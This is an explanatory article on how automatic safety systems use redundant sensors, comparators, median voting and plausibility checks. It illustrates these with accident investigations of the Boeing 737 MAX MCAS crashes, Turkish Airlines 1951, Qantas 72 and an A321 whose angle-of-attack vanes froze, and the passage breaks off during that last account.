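# Sensor voting and plausibility checks before automatic safety interventions

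## Why an automatic intervention should not depend on one sensor

An automatic safety intervention is an action a machine takes by itself to avert danger. For example, a car brakes before a collision, a chemical plant closes a valve, or a flight computer lowers an aircraft's nose to keep the wing from stalling. These actions depend on measurements, which are sometimes wrong. Engineers therefore check a signal before they let a machine act on it. They compare two sensors, take a vote among three, test whether a reading is physically possible, or combine sensors of different kinds. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the aircraft had a second sensor that an automatic function did not use.

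The 737 MAX has two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, that turn with the airflow to measure the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and Boeing found in wind-tunnel tests that the plane tended to pitch up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed.

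### What the vanes read

When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left vane, which mechanics had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. The two vanes disagreed by that amount from the take-off roll until the recording stopped, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). At one moment the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one minus 3.

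MCAS ran in one of two flight control computers at a time, and each computer took its angle-of-attack reading from the vane on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two alternated after that. This was the first flight of the day, so MCAS used the faulty left vane and not the right vane, which was giving a good reading.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. A single command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The captain countered with the electric trim switch on his control wheel, but using the switch also reset MCAS. Because the angle it received was still high, MCAS could start again five seconds after he let go. This happened more than twenty times in six and a half minutes. The captain kept up with it until he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too briefly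 each time. The nose-down movements accumulated until the first officer was pulling on the column with more than 100 pounds of force and still losing height. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Its left angle-of-attack vane reached 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, according to the investigators' first findings, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (2019). The bad value affected other systems too. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) describes a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for nearly the whole flight, and left-side airspeed and altitude readings that drifted away from those on the right. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), a review for safety engineers, describes what happened next. MCAS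 acted for nine seconds, then again. The crew cut the power to the electric trim, as Boeing and the regulator had advised after the first crash, but at their speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel impossible to turn. They appear to have switched the power back on. MCAS then acted once more before the crash, which killed 157 people.

A wrong reading might not have been fatal if MCAS had acted only once. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, listed the reliance on one vane first among the faults it required Boeing to correct. Next, it listed two features that made the error so dangerous: MCAS repeated its command after every pilot correction, and each command moved the stabilizer by another increment from its current position.

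### How the design passed certification

The American regulation on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires failures with worse consequences to be less likely. In the scheme that KNKT applies to MCAS, a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which leaves the crew too burdened to be relied on. A "catastrophic" failure, which prevents continued safe flight and landing, may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

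Besides the numerical limits, there is a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. When Boeing certified the MAX, this rule was in the regulator's guidance on 25.1309. The American regulation itself has included it since 2024, as the European one already did. The rule is needed because nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours for a single part. The rate has to be calculated, and the calculation can omit a cause of failure, such as a repair shop calibrating a vane wrongly.

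The rule applies only to failures classed as catastrophic, and Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Boeing based this rating on 2012 simulator trials in which the stabilizer moved as it would under a false MCAS command, up to the limit at the time of 0.6 degrees. The pilots could hold the nose up with the column alone. But the trials left out the failed vane that could cause such a command, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking column and airspeed and altitude warnings. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees and kept the rating. KNKT found that no simulator trial for the hazard assessment had let the stabilizer move that far. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim each one out.

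The safety of the design depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed official guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. The pilots of both Lion Air flights did pull on the column about that quickly, but this did not mean they had recognised what was wrong. The crew who flew the same aircraft with the same faulty vane the evening before the crash took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and twelve activations, to cut the electric trim, which saved the flight. Hampton and Daniels recount an earlier warning within Boeing, a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result catastrophic.

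The major rating then exempted the design from the analyses most likely to expose its weakness, which the procedures call for only when a failure is hazardous or catastrophic. One of these, failure modes and effects analysis, examines what happens if each part of a system fails. Another, fault tree analysis, starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Boeing did study one case of faulty air data, in which an aircraft loses one vane and then gets a wrong reading from the other. It found this double failure so improbable that the design complied. That conclusion may well be right for the cockpit displays, where pilots can compare two sides, but a wrong reading from one vane was enough to activate MCAS.

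A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single vane, because the single-failure rule excludes it whatever its record. Under a hazardous rating, a manufacturer could have argued either way about whether the vane was reliable enough. KNKT made a rough calculation from the 250 or so MAX aircraft in service, assuming that each had flown 2,000 hours, or 500,000 hours in total. With two vanes per aircraft, that meant one failure in a million vane-hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. A rate based on a single event is unreliable, however. The same document also records 25 stall warnings during or soon after take-off, mostly from vane faults, in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying. That is about one in 10 million hours, almost exactly the hazardous limit. Neither rate is close to the catastrophic limit of one in a billion.

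Both Boeing and its regulator suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concluded that a system that certifies such an aircraft is broken. The single-failure rule still looks sound for sensors. The failure came a step earlier, in the judgment of how bad a false activation would be. That judgment relied on pilots responding correctly and quickly.

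### An earlier case, and a signal that looked valid

Nine years before Lion Air 610, an older 737 crashed after an automatic system acted on one bad sensor. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when the reading from its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground with radio waves, jumped to minus 8 feet. The aircraft was nearly 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, relied on that altimeter. Because the aircraft was set up for landing, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it would just above a runway. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the glide path, raising the nose as the speed fell. The crew noticed too late to recover, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

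The autothrottle had the right altimeter as a backup, but would switch to it only if the left one marked its data as invalid. The left one sent minus 8 feet as a normal measurement, so the autothrottle never switched.

Some sensor failures are fairly easy to protect against because the system can detect them. When a wire breaks, for example, a circuit monitor flags the signal as unusable, and the system can discard it and use another. Other failures produce a wrong value with no flag. The 737 MAX's computers monitored the electrical circuits inside each angle-of-attack vane and would have rejected a vane with an electrical fault, but they accepted one that had working circuits and a 21-degree offset. The maintenance history of the Lion Air aircraft contains both kinds of failure. On the flights before the crash, warning flags had repeatedly appeared on the captain's display, which happens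 when the computers mark airspeed or altitude data as invalid. Mechanics responded by replacing the left vane, and the replacement had the undetected offset.

### Two ways to be wrong

An automatic system can make two kinds of error. A false intervention is an action when there is no danger. Engineers also call it a spurious trip, and drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes this way. A missed intervention is a failure to act in time when the danger is real. The MAX crashes and the Amsterdam crash all began with false interventions. Making a system harder to trigger reduces false interventions but makes missed ones more likely.

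If a very sensitive smoke alarm also turns on the sprinklers, burnt toast will soak the kitchen. The owner can make the alarm less sensitive, but then a smouldering sofa has to burn for longer before the sprinklers start. Requiring thirty seconds of continuous smoke prevents most false alarms from toast, but it also delays the response to every real fire by thirty seconds. Adding a second alarm and requiring both to detect smoke helps too, since smoke from toast may reach only one of them, but then a dead battery in either alarm disables the sprinklers. If either alarm can start the sprinklers on its own, they still work when one battery dies, but toast near either alarm can set them off.

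A rule that reduces false activations tends to increase missed ones, and vice versa. The size of the increase varies, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much harm each error does. For MCAS, a false activation was far more dangerous than a missed one. A false activation pushed the nose towards the ground, whereas a missed one would have left pilots with an aircraft that pitched up somewhat more readily near a stall, a condition airliners seldom approach.

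### The basic tools

A *channel* is one sensor together with the wiring and computing that carry its signal to the decision. The Boeing 737 MAX had two complete channels for angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them per flight, so its decisions had no redundancy even though the hardware did.

A *comparator* compares two channels and reacts when they differ by more than a set threshold. The MAX was supposed to have one for its angle-of-attack vanes, which would show pilots an AOA DISAGREE alert when the two readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 continuous seconds. Those 10 seconds are a *persistence time*, the time a condition must last before the system acts on it or rejects a sensor. It keeps a gust or a brief electrical glitch from setting off the alert. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator,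 about a fifth of customers according to KNKT. Neither of the two aircraft that crashed had the indicator. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, because it was not connected to MCAS. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare both vanes itself.

A *voter* derives one value or decision from three or more channels, for example by taking the median. If three vanes read 18, minus 3 and minus 2 degrees, the median is minus 2, so the outlying 18 does not distort the result. When each channel gives a yes or no, engineers call the rule *M-out-of-N*, meaning that the system intervenes when at least M of its N channels give a yes. The two smoke alarms that must agree are a 2-out-of-2 arrangement, and the pair in which either suffices is 1-out-of-2. A 2-out-of-3 rule still gives the right result if one channel gives a false yes or a false no.

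A *plausibility check* tests a signal against what is physically possible or expected at that moment, so it needs no second sensor of the same kind. An airliner climbing away from a runway cannot be flying at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, so a simple limit would have caught the Ethiopian vane's error. The Lion Air vane's error would have been harder to catch this way. A reading of 18 degrees is high, but high angles are what MCAS existed to deal with, and a limit tight enough to reject them would have made MCAS useless.

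All of these tools except the plausibility check rely on the channels failing independently. A *common-cause failure*, in which one cause such as ice makes several channels fail together, breaks that assumption. Each vane housing on the Lion Air aircraft contained two separate electrical pickups, called resolvers. One served the computer behind the stall warning, and the other served the chain that led to MCAS. On the accident flight, both pickups in the miscalibrated unit were off, so the stall warning and MCAS both responded to a false angle. Comparing the two pickups would not have revealed the error, because their readings agreed.

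### When doing nothing is safe

How many channels a system needs depends largely on what it can safely do when their readings become unreliable. Some systems can safely do nothing. MCAS can switch itself off for the rest of a flight, and the pilots can still fly the aircraft. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when it predicts a collision, can switch off and leave the driver to brake normally. For such systems, two channels and a comparator are largely sufficient. When the readings differ, the comparator cannot identify which is wrong, but the system should stop intervening in either case.

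Other systems must keep working when two sensors disagree. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so they cannot all shut down in mid-flight. Engineers call such a system fail-operational, and they call one that can shut down harmlessly fail-passive. A fail-operational system must choose a value to use despite the disagreement, so it needs a third channel or some other evidence about which sensor is wrong.

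## Comparing two sensors: the 737 MAX correction

When one angle-of-attack vane reads 18 degrees and the other reads minus 3, a comparison of the two cannot be used to identify the faulty vane. An investigator can identify it from the flight recorder, which also holds speed, pitch and altitude. Because the comparator lacks that data, its designer must decide in advance how the system responds when the vanes disagree. Using the higher reading causes a false intervention if a vane sticks high, while using the lower one means a real stall can go undetected if a vane sticks low. The average is 7.5 degrees, which is wrong whichever vane has failed. Designers therefore usually have the system switch the function off if the aircraft can fly without it.

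Boeing made this choice for MCAS. The corrected aircraft still has only two vanes. The main change was new software in the two flight control computers, which the FAA approved in November 2020, twenty months after it grounded the fleet.

### The split vane monitor

Both computers now receive both angle-of-attack readings, and logic called the split vane monitor compares them. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, which the FAA does not specify, the monitor switches off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Speed Trim is an older function of the same system that moves the stabilizer in manual flight when the aircraft drifts from its trimmed speed. A master caution comes on, and a light marked SPEED TRIM FAIL stays on for the rest of the flight. The pilots do not have to take any action.

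The monitor starts only after the flaps are up, which leaves no gap in protection because MCAS cannot act before then. It does not switch MCAS back on if the vanes come back into agreement. If it did, a vane with an intermittent fault could drop out and return several times in one flight, with another chance of a false activation each time.

Boeing based the 5.5-degree limit on the electromechanical tolerances of the vanes and on the airflow around the fuselage. The vanes sit on opposite sides of the nose, so a gust can briefly turn one more than the other even when both are working. A much tighter limit would switch MCAS off on healthy aircraft, but a looser one would leave it on despite larger sensor errors. A limit three times as wide would still have caught the errors in both accidents, since the vanes were about 21 degrees apart on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The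 exact limit matters for smaller errors, such as those from a slightly bent vane.

### The mid-value rule

When the two vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computers combine their readings into a single value for MCAS. They take the middle of three numbers: the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading, and the previous output, which starts at zero. If the vanes read 4 and 9 degrees, then 6 and 11, then 1 and 6, the outputs are 4, 6 and 6 degrees.

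| Step | Left vane | Right vane | Previous output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The vanes are 5 degrees apart throughout, so the split vane monitor does not react. At the third step, both readings drop by 5 degrees, but the output does not change. In general, the output stays the same as long as it lies between the two readings. Otherwise, it moves to the nearer reading.

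The FAA says the rule is meant to reduce the effect of an oscillating error that is too small for the monitor to catch. If a good vane holds steady at 5 degrees while a loose one swings between 2 and 8, an output that starts at 5 stays at 5, whereas an average of the two vanes would swing between 3.5 and 6.5.

A constant error in one vane can reach the output. If the left vane in the table is correct and the right one reads 5 degrees too high, the output is correct for two steps and 5 degrees too high at the third, and it stays too high as long as the vanes read 1 and 6. If instead the right vane is correct and the left one reads 5 degrees too low, the output is 5 degrees too low for two steps and correct at the third. The output follows the lower vane while the angle rises, and the higher one once the angle has fallen far enough.

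The output can therefore rise past the MCAS threshold only when both vanes read above it. A vane that reads too high cannot trigger MCAS early, although one that reads too low can delay it by up to 5.5 degrees of angle before reaching the monitor's limit. This tradeoff suits MCAS because a false activation is much more dangerous than a late one. With the Lion Air readings of 18 and minus 3 degrees and a previous output of zero, the middle value is zero, so the rule would have kept the bad reading out at that moment even without the monitor.

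The FAA had a board of specialists examine this logic separately from its normal certification work. They came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a federal transportation research centre, and none had worked on the original certification. They flew Boeing's engineering simulator with the vanes 5.4 degrees apart, just inside the limit. Their report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), calls the new angle-of-attack logic "safe and compliant". The simulator did not move, and the board relied on material that Boeing presented to it. But the mid-value rule is simple enough to check by hand, and doing so supports the board's conclusion.

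### Running on one vane

When a vane's electrical circuit breaks or shorts, the system can identify which vane has failed. The air data unit between that vane and the flight control computers stops marking the angle as valid, which leaves the computers with only one valid angle. MCAS keeps running on the remaining vane. The computers use neither the split vane monitor nor the mid-value rule, because there is no second reading to compare.

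For the rest of that flight, the automatic nose-down function again depends on one vane. The FAA accepts this because it keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available after the system has correctly located a failure. The agency considers a second, independent failure in the same flight extremely improbable. If the second vane did fail, any false activation would be limited to a single MCAS command of at most 2.5 degrees.

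Boeing had used nearly the same probability argument in the original certification, when a single wrong reading could activate MCAS. In the new design, that takes two failures. If the first vane's circuit fails after the flaps are up, there is also some evidence that the other vane is sound, because the monitor was comparing the two until then and a large offset in the other vane would already have switched MCAS off. The argument does not cover failures with a shared cause, such as a flock of birds that breaks one vane's wiring and bends the other vane.

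It also covers only one flight, so somebody has to repair the first vane before the next flight. The crew learn of the fault during the descent, when a checklist step brings up the SPEED TRIM FAIL light. Airlines may no longer dispatch an aircraft if Speed Trim or its warning light is out of order.

Changes to MCAS itself limit the damage from a false activation. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises to a high value, and the reading must first have been low and then gone high after the flaps came up. A vane stuck high since take-off never meets that condition. If a pilot trims against MCAS, it pauses, and afterwards it can complete only what remains of the original command. When the angle falls again, MCAS reverses the trim it applied.

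As a backstop, the computers track how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first activated. They shut down MCAS and Speed Trim before the stabilizer moves too far for the pilots to hold level flight with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this backstop to be needed. Still, these limits arguably contribute as much to safety as the sensor comparison does, because they also work when the comparison fails or has no readings to compare.

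### The message to the pilots

The AOA DISAGREE message, which had been missing from most of the fleet, is now standard on every MAX. The display software generates it separately from the split vane monitor and still uses wider limits than the monitor does, requiring the vanes to differ by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. If the vanes stay 7 degrees apart with the flaps up, MCAS switches off and the SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, but no AOA DISAGREE message appears. If they stay 15 degrees apart, the pilots get both the light and the message.

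The aircraft also uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude measurements, so a bad vane can make those wrong too, and switching MCAS off does not fix them. The checklist for the AOA DISAGREE message therefore sends the crew to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The FAA made the message compulsory because the new procedures rely on it, although it did not consider the missing message unsafe in itself.

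A bad vane can still set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column on that side. Regulators disagreed about whether pilots should be able to silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. FAA crews tried this in 42 simulator test cases. They could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that the crew did not detect. The FAA left the step out because it considered a false stall warning only a major failure, not a hazardous one.

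The European regulator, EASA, took the opposite position, and its revised procedure for unreliable airspeed allows pilots to pull the breaker. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes simulator trials that confirmed the old procedure overloaded the crew. Both agencies were trying to reduce the harm from the same faulty vane. The FAA's tests give real grounds for caution about the European remedy, but they do not show that crews can easily ignore the shaking.

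### Comparing the two computers

Comparing the vanes cannot catch a flight control computer that receives the right angles and sends the wrong command. During certification work on the redesign, engineers simulated faults in a flight control computer's processor and memory. According to the FAA board, the stabilizer moved nose-down in a way that the FAA office overseeing Boeing judged unacceptable. The faults were very unlikely, but Boeing reclassified them as catastrophic, so under the single-failure rule their low probability could not justify accepting them.

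Boeing responded with a second comparator, the cross-FCC trim monitor. One flight control computer (FCC) normally commands the stabilizer while the other stands by. Each FCC calculates the trim command independently and compares its result with the commands that both FCCs send out. A counter counts up while they differ and down while they agree. When it reaches one second, the FCC that detected the mismatch takes control of Speed Trim, including MCAS, and the other FCC's trim outputs are disabled.

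The standby computer uses the same input data as the active one. If each used its own sensors, they could calculate different commands although neither had failed. But because they share data, a wrong angle can lead both computers to the same wrong command, so this monitor cannot replace the comparison of the vanes.

It also has the basic weakness of a two-way comparison, since each computer uses its own calculation as the standard. The monitor runs on the same processor that calculates the trim, so a fault there could corrupt both. Boeing included this case in simulator trials with four airline crews, each of which flew at least four of the seven scenarios. In two of the scenarios, a computer sent a wrong trim command and also wrongly triggered the monitor, once with the autopilot on and once in manual flight. From these trials and its wider review, the FAA concluded that no failure of the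 Speed Trim system, which includes MCAS, now requires exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots.

Boeing had trouble keeping the two computers in agreement. During development flights, a STAB OUT OF TRIM warning light came on, which Boeing traced to differences in the data reaching the two computers. It revised the software so that the light would come on only as intended. Boeing also found that the logic comparing the trim commands could cause nuisance trips (alarms without a fault) in another monitor that works while the autopilot is on. To reduce these, it had the standby computer use the active computer's elevator commands directly. A corrupted elevator command could then affect the standby computer too, so Boeing added another monitor to check that signal.

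MCAS needed a similar change. When the active computer enters MCAS operation, the standby computer now checks that the active computer's signal is reasonable and then enters MCAS operation too. This prevents many of the interruptions that mismatched trim commands would cause. In both cases, Boeing reduced false alarms by making the computers less independent, and then had to guard against errors they could now share.

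A comparator can also fail silently. If the switch that blocks a computer's trim output is broken, nobody will notice until it is needed. The computers therefore test these switches at power-up and after every landing.

### Flying without MCAS

All of this assumes that the aircraft is safe with MCAS off, which seems to conflict with the reason for having it. American rules require the pull needed on the control column to increase as the angle of attack rises, so that pilots feel the approach to a stall. Without MCAS, the MAX's control column feels lighter than the rules allow in a few conditions, such as near a stall or in tight manoeuvres. If the aircraft needs MCAS to comply, why is it acceptable for MCAS to switch off when the two vanes disagree?

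Several critics raised this objection with the FAA when it proposed the changes. The agency received about 230 comments, and the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims were among those who questioned the basic design, including the loss of MCAS after a failure. Some commenters wanted Boeing to remove MCAS, and others asked for more redundancy.

The FAA answered in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the changes compulsory. An aircraft with everything working must meet the full standard, which includes the column forces, and MCAS is an accepted way to meet it. After a failure, the aircraft need only be able to continue flying and land safely, so a system must survive a single failure only if the aircraft cannot do that without it. A twin-engine airliner, for example, meets the full standard with both engines running but not necessarily after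 losing one. With MCAS off, a pilot at a high angle of attack does not feel the added pull but can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward.

This reasoning is sound if the aircraft flies safely without MCAS, which tests support. FAA pilots flew stalls with the system working and with it off, and found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour complied with the rules either way. An earlier simulator evaluation compared the MAX with the previous 737 generation in stall approaches, recoveries from unusual attitudes and escapes from wind shear. It found no difference in handling, whether or not MCAS was working, though it used an early version of the new software.

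EASA ran its own flight tests and reached the same conclusion about safety. It described the purpose of MCAS slightly differently, as necessary to comply fully with the rules on stall demonstrations as well as pitch control. But it found that the MAX remains stable without MCAS. That is strong evidence against the claim by Virginie Fricaudet, who heads a French association of victims' relatives, that the aircraft is "aerodynamically unstable".

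The monitor switches MCAS off when a vane has failed, which is also when the crew is probably more likely to need it. In normal flight the MAX should never reach an angle at which MCAS would act. But a failed vane can also give the crew false airspeeds and a false stall warning, and pilots in that position are probably more likely than usual to fly too slowly or pull up too hard. Switching MCAS off is still the better choice, because the lost function only made the column heavier, whereas a false activation could put the aircraft into a dive.

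The crew must still handle the bad vane's other effects, and here the critics have a stronger case. The Senate Commerce Committee's unsigned memo, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, objects that Boeing used better procedures and training in place of cockpit alerts that met the latest rule. The FAA relies on the previous 737 generation's record of more than 170 million flight hours with a similar alerting system. That record is impressive, but it comes mostly from flights on which no vane failed.

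The FAA's Technical Advisory Board raised a related concern about the airspeed and angle-of-attack disagreement messages. Both are amber cautions, although they now lead to steps that pilots must perform immediately from memory. The board noted that emergencies needing such a response normally get a red warning, and asked Boeing to give the two alerts their proper priority. This was one of eight longer-term items, four of which were still open when the board reported. Boeing or the FAA had completed all eleven items that the board required before the aircraft returned to service.

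Fricaudet also asked the European regulator to require a third sensor before the aircraft flew again. EASA replied that with the 737's old architecture this "would require a significant engineering effort", according to aviationnews.eu's *Europe lifts flight safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet*. A third vane would add little to MCAS, since the aircraft can do without that function. It would help more with the airspeed displays and the stall warning, because pilots still need these after a vane fails and have to know which side is correct. EASA did agree with Boeing to further improve the angle-of-attack data, to reduce the crew's workload after a single vane failure, and this work led to the enhanced angle-of-attack system of 2026.

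## Voting among three sensors, and how a wrong majority forms

The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, so two vanes and a comparator are enough for that function. An Airbus fly-by-wire airliner relies more heavily on its angle-of-attack data because, in normal operation, its computers keep the wing from stalling even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Airbus fits these aircraft with three vanes, each connected to its own air data unit, so that the computers can lose one channel and still provide this protection.

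### Taking the middle value

Suppose three vanes read 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 degrees, and then the second jumps to 30. The average rises to 12.8 degrees, but the median only moves from 4.1 to 4.3. If the same vane drops to minus 10 instead, the median is 4.0. With one faulty vane, the median always stays within the range of the two good readings, however large the fault is. This protection applies even before the computers have identified the faulty vane.

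The third reading lets the computers identify the outlier. With readings of 4.0, 4.3 and 30 degrees, two vanes are within 0.3 degrees of the median and the other is 25.7 degrees away. If the difference lasts, the computers can reject the outlying channel and continue with the other two.

After the computers reject one channel, the aircraft keeps all its functions, but the computers can no longer use a majority to identify a faulty channel. If the two remaining channels later disagree, the aircraft changes from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. A "law" here is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into control-surface movements. In alternate law the pilots can still fly the aircraft, but a stall warning replaces the automatic protection against stalling.

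Median voting among three vanes works as long as no more than one is wrong at a time. If two vanes are wrong by a similar amount in the same direction, the median is also wrong, and the computers reject the good vane.

### Why the A330 averaged two vanes

On the Airbus A330 and A340, this could happen even when all three vanes were working. Vane 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips slightly sideways, the airflow differs between the two sides. If the true angle is 4 degrees, for example, the left vane might read 3 and both right vanes 5. The median is 5 because the right side has two votes, while the average of vanes 1 and 2 is the correct 4.

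Airbus had this problem on an A340 test flight in December 1991. Vane 1 was right, but vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers, using logic carried over from the smaller A320, rejected the air data from unit 1. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed this history after a 2008 accident involving a Qantas A330, and its report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the algorithm that Airbus wrote in response to the test flight.

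For most measurements, the new algorithm used the median. For angle of attack it used the average of vanes 1 and 2, and vane 3 served only as a check on them. The computers compared all three readings 25 times a second and applied three safeguards:

- If any reading stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight. The pilots received no message about this.
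- As soon as vane 1 or vane 2 moved too far from the median, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- At other times, a rate limit kept the average from changing too quickly.

These safeguards handle a lasting fault well. If vane 1 jumps to 30 degrees and stays there, the hold starts at once, so the false reading does not reach the flight controls. After 1 second the computers reject unit 1, and at 1.2 seconds they start using the average of vanes 2 and 3. A single spike shorter than a second is over before the hold ends.

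Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time the aircraft could rely on a remembered angle while manoeuvring. When the hold ended, the computers needed a new reading, so for one sample they used the current average of vanes 1 and 2 without applying the rate limit or checking it against vane 3.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when air data unit 1 began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into its correct data. The unit's processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Its built-in tests did not cover this kind of fault, so it sent the spikes out as valid data. The other two units worked normally.

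The algorithm filtered out almost all of the spikes. But two minutes after they began, one spike started a hold and another was present when the hold ended. Airbus later reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation with the values below. (The elevators are the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose.)

| Time since the first spike began | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Angle the computers used |
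|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, which would mean a deep stall if it were true. In response, the automatic protection against high angles of attack moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and another automatic function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 more. The rate limit then prolonged the error by also slowing the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The median of the three channels would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees throughout.

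A spike of more than 57.7 degrees would have done less harm. With channel 2 at 2.3 degrees, it would have pushed the computed angle above 30 degrees, and the aircraft would have changed to alternate law, which does not include the first of the two functions.

The aircraft lost only 690 feet in the dive, but almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling, according to the ATSB. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

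The A330's backup computers did not prevent a second dive. Each of its three primary flight control computers has two halves that check each other. The halves read the angle at slightly different moments, so they calculated different elevator positions during the spike. The aircraft treated this as a computer fault and passed control to another computer, which ran the same algorithm on the same data. That computer commanded the second dive, which was weaker, less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

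The 1-second persistence rule was meant to protect good sensors, but on this flight it left the faulty unit 1 in use because none of the unit's angle-of-attack spikes lasted a full second.

### How the flaw got through

In its safety assessment, Airbus had rated a false nose-down command that the crew could not counteract as hazardous, but applied the stricter limit for catastrophic failures. The hazardous rating proved sound, unlike Boeing's rating for MCAS. Nobody died, and the ATSB considered a much worse outcome very unlikely. The speed-related function does not work at approach speeds, and in simulations of a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet.

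The assessment missed the possibility that repeated spikes could trigger the command. Airbus had considered a single vane drifting away and single spikes, and had concluded that no fault in one air data unit could cause the dive. The unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at a design change of this kind.

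The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the changes between modes. This would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but it seems reasonable for an algorithm with one hold and one way out of it.

The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate within the limit for a hazardous failure. As with the Lion Air vane, a rate calculated from one event is very uncertain. The same air data unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, so the outcome depended heavily on the timing of the spikes.

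Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold but kept the average of vanes 1 and 2. The new software also checks each channel for repeated swings and rejects any unsteady channel for the rest of the flight. Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009, and in 2011 EASA certified the later software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models. In the meantime, crews had a new procedure for switching off a unit that failed in this way.

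### Two vanes frozen near Pamplona

The redesign dealt with a fault in one channel, but six years after the Qantas accident, two channels failed together on an Airbus A321.

The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze in place. From then on, their channels gave constant readings of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

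At first, neither reading was far wrong. The aircraft was still climbing at a similar angle, and vane 3 was close enough to the other two to pass the computers' comparison. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, so Airbus lowers the angle at which the stall protection acts as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 this limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees, and the computers' value was 4.5. The protection allows one extra degree while the autopilot is on, so it did not act until the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the speed display, switched the autopilot off. The protection then became active immediately and lowered the nose.

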